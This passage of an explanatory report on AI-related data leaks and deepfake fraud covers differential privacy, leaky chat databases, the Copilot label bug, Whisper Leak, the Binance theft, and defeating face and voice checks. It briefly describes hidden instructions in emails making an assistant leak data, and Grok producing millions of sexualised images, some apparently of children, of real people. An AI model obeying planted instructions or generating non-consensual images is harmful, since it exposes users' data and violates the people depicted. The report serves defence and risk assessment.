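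This also limits every membership inference attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. With ε at 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attack with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most about 7.4% of the training records. With ε at 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, and at the same false positive rate the formula rules out almost nothing. The real risk is often lower than the formula allows, but the developer can no longer prove it. An insurer should therefore ask a supplier for the value of ε. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on judging such claims.

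To meet the definition, developers usually change how the model learns. They calculate the gradient separately for each training example and shrink any that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much one example can change the weights. They then add random noise to the total before updating the weights. The noise hides the effect of any single example, but the model can still learn patterns shared by many examples.

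Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, used differential privacy throughout its main training, with ε, the limit on privacy loss, set to 2. Sinha and colleagues tested it on about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences in wording. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some. However, the guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people or whole documents. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, so in the worst case ε for that document would be 7 × 2 = 14, which is almost no guarantee.

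The cost in accuracy was large:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2, from 2019 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the individual claims. On science topics, 39.5% of claims were correct for VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and different training data, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before any of the reference articles existed. VaultGemma often made false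 claims instead of leaving out facts it hadn't learned.

Differential privacy during fine-tuning matters more to the insurer, because its own letters enter the model at that point. It does not protect the data from the model's original training, and it makes the model less accurate. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model's score on a news-sorting test fell from 90.1% without differential privacy to 77.1% with ε at 8. Tightening ε to 3 lowered the score by less than two further points, so most of the loss came from using the method at all. On a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 79.5% to 48.3% with ε at 8.

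Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to see how often a fact must recur before a differentially private model learns it. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even after 60 repetitions in each of 15 passes. This suits an insurer that wants the model to learn its style but not its customers' details. An insurer that wants the model to use facts from policyholders' files would do better to leave the files out of training and let the assistant look them up, which moves the risk of a leak from the weights to the software around the model.

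## How do conversations, company documents and secrets leak from the systems around a model?

The insurer's assistant depends on ordinary software to store its conversations, decide which files the model may read, and send answers over a network. Any of these programs can leak data while the model works as intended, and so can the people who use and maintain them. Hostile emails and training-data extraction exploit the way language models work, but many leaks have causes that are also common in systems without language models.

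### Conversations in an open database

Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes its users' questions to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In January 2026, an independent security researcher who goes by Harry found that strangers could read the app's stored conversations. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Those totals are his own, and he analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users.

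Chat & Ask AI kept its data in Google Firebase, a ready-made storage service for app developers. Safe storage needs both authentication, which establishes who is asking for a record, and authorisation, which establishes whether that person may see it. By default, 404 Media explains, Firebase makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, so developers have to add rules about what such users can open. The app's settings gave these users access to its storage. A rule that people may read only their own conversations would have kept them out.

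Each user's file contained their complete chat history with timestamps, the settings they had chosen and the name they had given the chatbot. Some people had asked about suicide or about making illegal drugs. The app's developer ran the database, so the companies that supplied the models could not have prevented the leak, even by training the models better. People who choose such an app because it offers a well-known model still depend on the app's developer to store their chats securely.

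### Confidential emails in a summary

Microsoft 365 Copilot can normally use anything that the employee asking the question is allowed to open. An employer can narrow this by labelling an email "confidential" and setting data loss prevention rules, which restrict what software may do with labelled material. The employee might then be able to read an email that Copilot is not allowed to use.

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in early 2026 these rules, though active, failed to stop Copilot Chat from summarising labelled emails in employees' Sent and Draft folders. The fault came to light on 21 January. Microsoft blamed an unspecified error in its code and began rolling out a fix in early February.

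Microsoft told the news site BleepingComputer that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. But an entry in the OECD's incident database, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, calls the fault a violation of privacy rights that caused "unauthorized access to private emails". The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. Microsoft's description fits the reported facts better, because the employees were reading summaries of mail they could have opened themselves.

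The failure still mattered because employers had set those rules to limit where confidential information goes. Suppose a claims handler drafts a confidential email saying that a policyholder may be committing fraud. If the assistant includes the suspicion in a summary, the handler may paste it into an unlabeled file that the whole department can read. If the email is in the prompt, a hidden instruction there could also make the assistant leak it, as EchoLeak showed. The labels would have been a second barrier against such a theft, but some of them didn't work for a few weeks.

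Even when every access rule works, an assistant can show employees sensitive documents because their access rights were always too broad. Many employees can open folders they have never heard of. The insurer's spreadsheet of injuries stayed private mainly because nobody in the other department knew where to look. An assistant that searches every permitted folder removes that protection.

### What users give away

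People also publish private conversations themselves. Most chatbots let users create a link to a conversation, and anyone with the link can read it. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, collected 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini had shared. They used a language model to look for private data and found a privacy risk in 8,131 conversations (8%). Most of the disclosures were names and other identifiers (49%) or locations (40%). Financial details accounted for 4%, and health details and login data for 3% each. The login data included access tokens, which can let a stranger into an account if they still work.

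In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter, compared with the 25% expected if they were spread evenly. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users become less careful as a conversation goes on. Another possibility is that some tasks only require personal details near the end. Someone who wants help with a letter, for example, may discuss the wording first and add the real name and address last. In either case, a warning at the start of a chat comes too early for most of these disclosures. The study recommends a scan at the moment of sharing, which would be better timed.

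The 8% applies only to conversations that people chose to share, so it is weak evidence about private ones, which may well be more sensitive. People who shared a conversation may also have meant the link for just one friend. In summer 2025, OpenAI removed an option that let search engines find shared chats, after conversations that users had thought were private appeared in Google's results.

Employees commonly make the mistake of pasting company secrets into chatbots their employer hasn't approved. Senior staff make similar mistakes. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had uploaded unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. Most staff in CISA's parent department could not use ChatGPT, but the acting head had obtained an exception. The uploads set off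 automatic warnings, but the documents were already on OpenAI's servers by then.

The insurer could block public chatbots on its computers, but some staff would probably use them on their own phones, where it can't see what they paste. An approved assistant with agreed limits on storing data and training on it gives them less reason to do so.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Encryption hides the words of a conversation from anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's wireless network, but it doesn't hide the size of each packet or when it was sent. Chatbots usually send an answer a few tokens at a time as the model produces it, so the packet sizes and the pauses between them form a pattern that depends on the answer.

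In *Whisper Leak*, a November 2025 study, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested how much this pattern reveals. They asked 28 language models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timings alone. To make the test realistic, they estimated the results for an observer who sees 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. With many of the models, the observer could identify 5–20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms.

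The attack detects only topics that the observer has chosen in advance and trained a classifier to recognize. It can't recover a policy number or a sentence, so it would be more useful to a government looking for people who ask about a banned subject than to a thief looking for insurance files. OpenAI, Microsoft and others responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, which makes the original sizes harder to infer. McDonald and Bar Or also tested sending tokens in batches and inserting dummy packets. All three measures made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

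### Tampering and theft by insiders

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. California time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI didn't publicly name the person. The change required no training or technical attack. A model follows its standing instructions in every conversation, so anyone who can edit them can change its behaviour for all users within minutes.

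xAI already had a rule that a colleague must review such changes, and by its own account, the person had got round it. The company promised further checks, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of the instructions so that outsiders could spot changes. Publication helps only with the text that is published. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours, and xAI traced them to an update in other code that fed instructions to the bot.

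Insiders can also steal company secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models, while secretly working with technology companies in China. According to the indictment, he copied material from internal files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He thus avoided transferring the original files, which Google's monitoring was more likely to detect.

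The uploads began in May 2022. Google found them in December 2023, when it reviewed records of Ding's network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Prosecutors also said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at an office entrance in the United States while he was in China, so the entry log recorded the scan correctly but wrongly suggested that he was there.

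### How outsiders got an insider's access at Binance

An outsider who takes over an employee's computer can do much of what the employee can do. On 29 October 2026, thieves used such access to take about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. The fullest account of the preparations is Binance's own report, which *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes at length.

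In June, an engineer who helped run Binance's wallet systems clicked on a malicious search ad and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

The attackers approached a second engineer in September on a real job site, posing as a project director. The company they claimed to represent did not exist, and one interview was a video call with its supposed chief executive (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Near the end of the process, they asked the engineer to download a coding test. He downloaded it on his work computer, and it installed malware that his security software didn't recognise.

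On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more machines. One belonged to the engineer they had first reached in June, and on it they found a credential for deploying programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, they logged on to the other machine, used the credential to deploy their own program, and ran a script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets had sent 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attackers. The attackers then took other currencies, and by 3 November companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds.

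Binance says it had detected and stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If that count is complete, Binance stopped about 98% of the attacks, but the one it missed cost more than most companies are worth.

### What is known about the AI tool's part

The tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, but they used the stolen credential to get from there to the wallets. Some headlines gave the tool a bigger role than the evidence supports. Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells protection against suspicious video calls, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element. He says "none of it required a model" about the other steps, which were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission.

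Binance doesn't explain in its published account how the tool gave access to the other computers. There are at least three possibilities, each requiring a different fix. The tool may have had permission to run commands on many machines, so that anyone logged in as the second engineer could use it to reach his colleagues' computers. The attackers may have hijacked the tool with a prompt injection. Or they may have altered the tool's code so that it delivered malware to the people who used it.

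Binance's statements since then point towards the first explanation. Its co-chief executive, Yi He, said in late November that the company had loosened some permissions during that year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that relies on a Yahoo Finance report, quotes her as saying that the theft may be connected to overly broad access rights granted while the company introduced its internal AI tools. It adds that the final technical cause was still unknown on 29 November. Broad permissions are therefore the most likely explanation, but nobody outside the investigation can yet rule out the others.

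### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that each person and program should have only the access their current work requires. Suppose the insurer has 5,000 open claims and 100 claims handlers, who each work on 50 of them. If the assistant can search every claim for every handler, one stolen login exposes 5,000 files. Limiting the assistant to the handler's own claims doesn't make the login harder to steal, but it reduces the number of exposed files to 50.

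AI tools make this principle easy to break because they often run under their own accounts. If a tool's account can open everything and any employee can give the tool orders, then in practice every employee can open everything, regardless of their own permissions. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. The usual remedy is to have the tool act with the permissions of the person using it. If the tool at Binance did have broad permissions, this remedy would have limited the attackers to what the second engineer could access on his own.

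Strict limits on data access are hard to maintain because they are inconvenient. An AI assistant gives better answers when it can see more files, and a claims handler covering for a sick colleague needs that colleague's claims at once. When criminals tried to bribe staff at several crypto exchanges in 2025, Binance and Kraken blocked them with AI monitoring and tight access rules, while Coinbase lost customer data, according to DL News' *Binance and Kraken dodged Coinbase-style breaches using AI, employee access rules*. A year later, Binance had relaxed some of its rules, but it now plans to give workers only the information they need for their jobs.

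Least privilege does much less against someone like Ding, whose job gave him legitimate access to a good part of what he took.

### Two people for every change

The change to Grok's instructions is an obvious argument for requiring two people to approve any change to an important system. A written rule wasn't enough at xAI, so the software has to enforce it, for instance by refusing to load any instructions that lack a second person's digital signature. The July incident shows that the rule also has to cover every route by which text reaches the model.

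The benefit depends on how independent the two people are. If an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any one engineer's computer, and the chances are independent, the probability of controlling two particular computers is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400

At Binance the chances were far from independent, because the attackers used one computer to take over the next and ended up with three. If the exchange had required a second engineer to approve new programs on its servers, the attackers might have clicked "approve" themselves on that engineer's computer. To stop them, the approval would have to come from something they didn't control, such as a physical security key that the second engineer has to touch, and the engineer would have to look at what he was approving.

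The insurer could require staff approval for changes to the assistant's instructions, tools and access rights, and to policyholders' bank details. Requiring it for every letter would slow the work so much that staff would soon approve letters without reading them.

### Deleting conversations

A retention limit sets how long a company keeps data before deleting it. This reduces what a leak exposes, even if no one foresaw the fault that caused the leak. A limit would have helped most at Chat & Ask AI, where the database held each user's complete history. If people use an app at a steady rate for two years and it deletes messages after 30 days, a leak exposes 30 of 730 days' worth of messages, or about 4%.

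However, users like to find their old chats, and an insurer may have a legal duty to keep correspondence about a claim. Courts can also override a company's retention limits. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. That duty lasted until September. A retention limit also has to cover backups and suppliers' copies, or deleted conversations will still exist there.

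### Keeping and reading logs

A log for an AI assistant records what it read and did, when, and on whose behalf. After the Copilot fault, only companies with such a log could list the confidential emails that Copilot had summarised.

Google had the records it needed to catch Ding, but didn't look through them until more than a year and a half after his first upload. A person or program therefore needs to check logs for odd patterns while there is still time to act. In the Binance case, the transfers were far too quick for a person to stop, but the attackers had taken over two engineers' machines nine days earlier, which was a better time to catch them. Once such transfers start, a fixed limit on how much money can leave in an hour would do more than any log to reduce the loss.

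A log that copies every conversation in full is one more database that can leak. The insurer could instead record the names of the files the assistant opened but not their contents. It could also keep the log longer than the conversations and store it where the people it covers can't edit it.

Often the first person who could raise an alarm is the employee who made the mistake. Segal points out that the job interview was designed to discourage this, since an engineer who became suspicious would have had to tell his employer that he was looking for another job and had run a stranger's code on a company laptop. Segal has no information on whether this happened at Binance. He advises companies to promise in advance not to punish staff who report such a mistake, and to run outside code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards. Binance took a stricter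 approach after the theft. It tested its staff with simulated phishing and other tricks, and gave the seven who failed a serious warning that they could lose their jobs if they failed again. That may make staff more careful, but it also gives anyone who has already clicked a reason not to report it.

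## How are deepfakes used against people and identity checks?

Deepfake software lets a fraudster impersonate a real person whom the victim already trusts or a computer already recognises. The thieves who targeted Binance's engineers invented a company and a chief executive instead.

### How deepfakes are made

A voice-cloning system usually has two parts. One turns a short recording into a list of numbers describing the speaker's voice, and the other produces speech from those numbers and typed text. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that its Voice Engine needed only 15 seconds of speech, and some systems that anyone can download now need less. Voice conversion, a related method, changes a speaker's voice while they talk but keeps their words and timing, so a fraudster can use it during a phone call.

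*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, explains that face-swap software separates the features that identify a face from those that change, such as pose. The software then draws the victim's face making the attacker's movements. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) explains that one public photograph and a consumer graphics card are enough to do this live.

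A video generator typically starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the frames fit a description, a photograph or a voice recording. Generating a whole scene takes more computing power than swapping a face, so fraudsters are more likely to prepare generated scenes in advance.

These tools all copy how a person looks and sounds but not what that person knows, so an attacker with a perfect copy of a manager's voice may still be unable to answer a question about last week's meeting.

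### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and joined a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

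The employee was the only real person in the meeting. According to RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, the fraudsters had created the other participants from genuine past online meetings. The Hong Kong government describes the fake meeting as pre-recorded, which fits the employee's account in The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. He recalled that the finance chief spent most of the time giving instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry. The fraudsters had good reason to leave no time for questions, because a recording can't answer unexpected ones.

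The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five local bank accounts over about a week. Arup told the South China Morning Post that none of its internal systems were compromised. The fraudsters didn't need to break into them because an authorised employee made the payments.

He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. If he had called the real finance chief on a number from the company directory before the first transfer, Arup would probably have lost nothing. A call halfway through the week would have saved part of the money. He may have thought the meeting had already confirmed that the request was genuine, since in early 2024 few people would have expected a whole group of colleagues on a video call to be fake.

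### Fake meetings and fake lawyers since Arup

The same method still worked in 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a victim who received a WhatsApp message with the photograph of the Secretary to the Cabinet, a top civil servant. He then received an email from an address at Proton, a public email service, requesting urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. It included a letter promising repayment within 15 business days. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom meeting that seemed to include Singapore's prime minister. Afterwards, he transferred at least S$4.9 million. He discovered the scam on 14 May, when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

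Police later obtained footage of the meeting and analysed it in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (Singapore Police Force, 2026). The speakers' lips didn't match their words, and all the speech came from a single account. The police concluded that the fraudsters had laid false audio over recorded video. The fraudsters had also tailored the recording to the victim, whose attendance the fake prime minister acknowledged in the closing remarks. A man posing as a lawyer then persuaded the victim to pay.

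Another fake lawyer helped to deceive the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) bases its account on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. In February 2026, the chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for help with an overseas transaction. A caller then confirmed the request in the cloned voice of a senior partner at a well-known law firm. The chairman told his finance department to send the money, and €95 million went abroad. Roughly €53 million was later recovered and some €36 million is still missing. (The sources' figures leave about €6 million unexplained.)

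US prosecutors believe that one group attempted this kind of fraud on a large scale. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three men on 5 November. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes their methods as AI-generated voices and faces of executives and lawyers. The men allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half and stole about $129 million. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* lists hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company among the victims. These are still allegations, and the three men were awaiting extradition from Spain and Britain when the charges became public.

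### Confirmation through a second channel

The supposed lawyers make secrecy seem normal. In the May 2026 case and an earlier one in Singapore, the victim signed a non-disclosure agreement before the fake meeting. Someone who has promised secrecy is less likely to ask a colleague about the transaction, and that conversation is the most likely to expose the fraud.

Fideuram's chairman received the request by WhatsApp and a confirmation by phone, but the fraudsters controlled both channels. A confirmation is useful only if the employee starts it, using contact details the company had before the request arrived. Similarly, ten familiar faces in a video meeting are no better evidence than one if a single fraudster can generate them all.

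The call also has to reach the person whose authority the request depends on, which in Fideuram's case was Intesa's chief executive. If Fideuram's finance staff had called the chairman on his usual number, he would have told them to go ahead, because he believed the request himself.

Calling back takes time, so the insurer could require it only for large payments and for changes to bank details. It can also fail if an attacker has taken over the phone number. Approval by a second employee adds some protection if that person checks the request independently.

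If the check comes too late, a quick report to the bank can still help recover the money. In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore sent more than $499,000 after a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of his chief executive. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), he became suspicious the next day, when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. He alerted the bank quickly, and by the following day the police had secured all the money he had sent.

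### How a face check works

Companies that open accounts online often ask new customers to photograph an identity document and then record their face. Face-matching software turns the document photo and an image from the recording into two lists of numbers and accepts the customer if the lists are similar enough. A liveness test is meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. Passive tests look for signs of a fake in ordinary video, while active tests ask the customer to do something, such as turn their head.

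*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains how a live face swap can defeat both the face match and an active liveness test. The attacker needs only the victim's identity document, because software can make the fake face from its photograph. The fake face passes the match because it resembles that photograph. It passes the liveness test because it turns when the attacker turns their head as instructed.

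In early 2024, Hong Kong police said that fraudsters had used deepfakes at least 20 times to get past face checks with stolen identity cards. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the field, describes systems such as those at border control as much harder to fool than online ones. One likely reason is that travellers must appear in person before a camera the authorities control.

### In front of the camera or into the stream

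In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something in front of a real camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen playing a video. The camera may also record glare, the edge of the screen or the flatness of the paper, which a liveness test can look for.

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with a fake one, usually by using a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. The identity check then receives the fake directly, without any glare or screen edges.

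The difference matters when a company buys an identity check. Firc and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing such products, doesn't cover injection through a virtual camera, so a product can do well in that test and still be vulnerable to injection. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, has covered injection attacks since 2024, and the insurer should ask its supplier for results on both.

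Software can look for signs of a virtual camera, though an attacker who controls the device can try to hide them. *When AI Meets Wall Street* also recommends checking the person's skin for faint traces of a pulse, which generated video often lacks, and giving random instructions with strict time limits.

### A test with live face swaps

Firc and colleagues tested random instructions as a defense against live injection attacks. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36 and impersonated someone else in 72, using either DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion, both free face-swap programs. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions in random order.

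The researchers scored the video with an existing detector that had not been trained on either program. The table gives the probability that the detector scored a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording (0.5 is what guessing would give).

| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
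| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Most differences between the actions are too small to be reliable with six people. The clearest is that covering part of the face made FaceFusion harder to detect than holding still. The researchers had turned on a FaceFusion feature that preserves hands in front of the face, which probably explains the result, but they didn't repeat the test with it off. Asking people to cover part of their face, which exposed older face swaps, may therefore do little against a program designed to handle it.

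Combining all the actions in a session worked much better than using any one of them. The score for whole sessions was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 across the actions. Attackers also took longer to complete an action, partly because of the software. Their median time was 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 with FaceFusion, compared with 3.1 for genuine users. A strict time limit would use this difference, but it could also shut out genuine users who move slowly or have a poor connection.

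As a complete identity check, the system let through two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. At that rate, an insurer would turn away about 1,100 of every 10,000 honest applicants. The true rates could be quite different, because the sample was small and the researchers left out sessions in which somebody ran out of time. They describe the study as a proof of concept, and they did not test any commercial product.

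### Voice checks

A voice check works much like face matching, but it compares lists of numbers that describe voices. The attacker doesn't need a virtual camera or similar tool, because a phone line carries whatever sound the caller sends. Phone calls also lose some of the fine detail in speech that might reveal a cloned voice.

Some systems check that a caller is live by having them repeat a random phrase. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) notes that a deepfake recorded in advance would not contain the phrase. However, a voice-cloning system that works from typed text can produce any phrase, so this test mainly stops recordings.

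Voice checks are easier to fool when an attacker can try more than once. In an independent 2023 test, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo altered cloned speech to remove signs that it was artificial. They fooled some of the less sophisticated systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, they succeeded 10% of the time with one four-second attack and more than 40% of the time with less than 30 seconds of speech. Both the checks and the cloning software have changed since then, so the figures don't describe current products.

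OpenAI recommended in 2024 that banks phase out voice checks for account access. The insurer could still use its voice check to spot suspicious calls, but a matching voice shouldn't be enough to change a policyholder's bank details. Calling the policyholder back on the number on file would be safer.

### What the official loss figures count

The FBI's 2025 annual report on internet crime was the first to include a total for AI-related complaints. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint and made up about 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to all internet crime reported to the FBI.

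The FBI's $893 million figure covers complaints that refer to AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so it is not a count of deepfakes. Those complaints can also involve fake social media profiles or identity documents, and some victims may be wrong about how the fraudster deceived them. But the figure leaves out victims who don't mention AI because they never suspected a cloned voice, and the many who don't complain to the FBI. The FBI says the true figure may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

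Scams using fake executives accounted for only a small part of this total, while investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%. Older adults lost $352 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Its examples of AI fraud include deepfakes that advertise investments and calls in the cloned voice of a relative in trouble. Families can check such a call the same way a company can, by hanging up and calling the person's usual number.

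### Sexual images made without consent

A fake sexual image can harm the person it shows even if everyone knows it is fake, so confirmation through a second channel is little help. Blackmailers can also use such images. In December 2024, a member of Hong Kong's legislature asked the government about reports that legislators in Hong Kong and Macao had received faked pornographic pictures of themselves from blackmailers.

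Making such an image once took some effort, but in late December 2025 people began using Grok to do it on a large scale. They replied to photographs on X and asked Grok to undress the people in them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't examine the users' requests, so its estimate doesn't separate out images of real people made without their consent.

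X first limited image editing to paying users. In mid-January 2026, it said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. The European Commission opened its own later that month.

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, though copies can spread widely in that time. The law's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably doesn't cover many of the bikini pictures. In England and Wales, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been an offence since February 2026, even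 if nobody shares the image.

### Political fakes

Some political deepfakes target a few officials. In mid-2025, someone posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voice messages for at least two of the five. A foreign minister's staff can check such a message by calling the State Department.

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake of a news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She publicly denied it and won with about 63% of the vote, so the fake didn't decide the result. In a close election, a fake released the evening before the vote could do more damage, because the candidate and broadcasters would have only hours to correct it.

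## Can software or people tell a deepfake from a real recording?

Software and people can sometimes identify a deepfake from the recording or image alone. That would let broadcasters correct an election deepfake within minutes, and let an insurer reject a picture of an invented flood before paying. But many detectors that score almost perfectly on older fakes do little better than guessing on new ones, and most people need training to do much better than that.

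### What detectors look for

Developers usually train a detector on thousands of recordings labelled real or fake, and the detector learns which differences to use. Some differences come from how generators work. A typical image generator produces a small grid of numbers, then enlarges it into a full picture, which leaves faint patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Viewers can't see these patterns, but software can find them by measuring how much of the picture consists of repeating patterns of each width. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, explain that older generators, current ones and face-swap programs leave different traces, so a detector trained to find one kind can miss the others.

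Some detectors compare the sound with the picture. A speaker's lips close for the sounds p, b and m, so a mouth that stays open on one of them suggests that someone replaced the voice or redrew the mouth. Singapore's police found a mismatch between lips and words in the fake meeting with the prime minister. A live face swap may pass this test because the lips follow the attacker's own speech.

Lighting can also be a clue. If the only window in a room is on the left, every face should be brighter on the left, and the reflections in both eyes should agree. A face pasted in from another video often doesn't match the lighting of the scene. But a generator that produces the whole scene at once may light it consistently, and many recordings contain no clear shadows to check.

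### How the signs disappear

Compression shrinks image and video files by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice, including many of the traces a generator leaves. A photograph sent through a messaging app may be compressed twice, once on the phone and once in the app. Playing a deepfake on a screen and filming it can remove even more of these traces, and the new file has the noise and compression of a real camera.

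Compression can also distort the tests. If the real photographs in a training collection are compressed and the fakes aren't, a detector can score well by recognising compression, without learning anything about fakes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that compression and resolution distorted the results on GenImage, a collection of millions of pictures, and that simple changes in quality defeat most open-source detectors.

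A new generator causes a different problem, because it may leave traces that the detector has never seen, or fewer traces of any kind.

### Fakes collected from real use

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how well detectors work outside the laboratory. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024 on social media or TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. A trained team labelled each item real or fake, tracing the original where possible.

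Their main measure was the AUC ("area under the curve"), also used above in the test with live face swaps. A detector that always scores fakes higher than real recordings has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector with a high AUC can still make many mistakes with a badly chosen threshold.

| Material | Average fall in AUC, open detectors | Accuracy of the best commercial tool | Share of fakes that tool caught |
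|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 50% | 78% | 77% |
| Audio | 48% | 89% | 84% |
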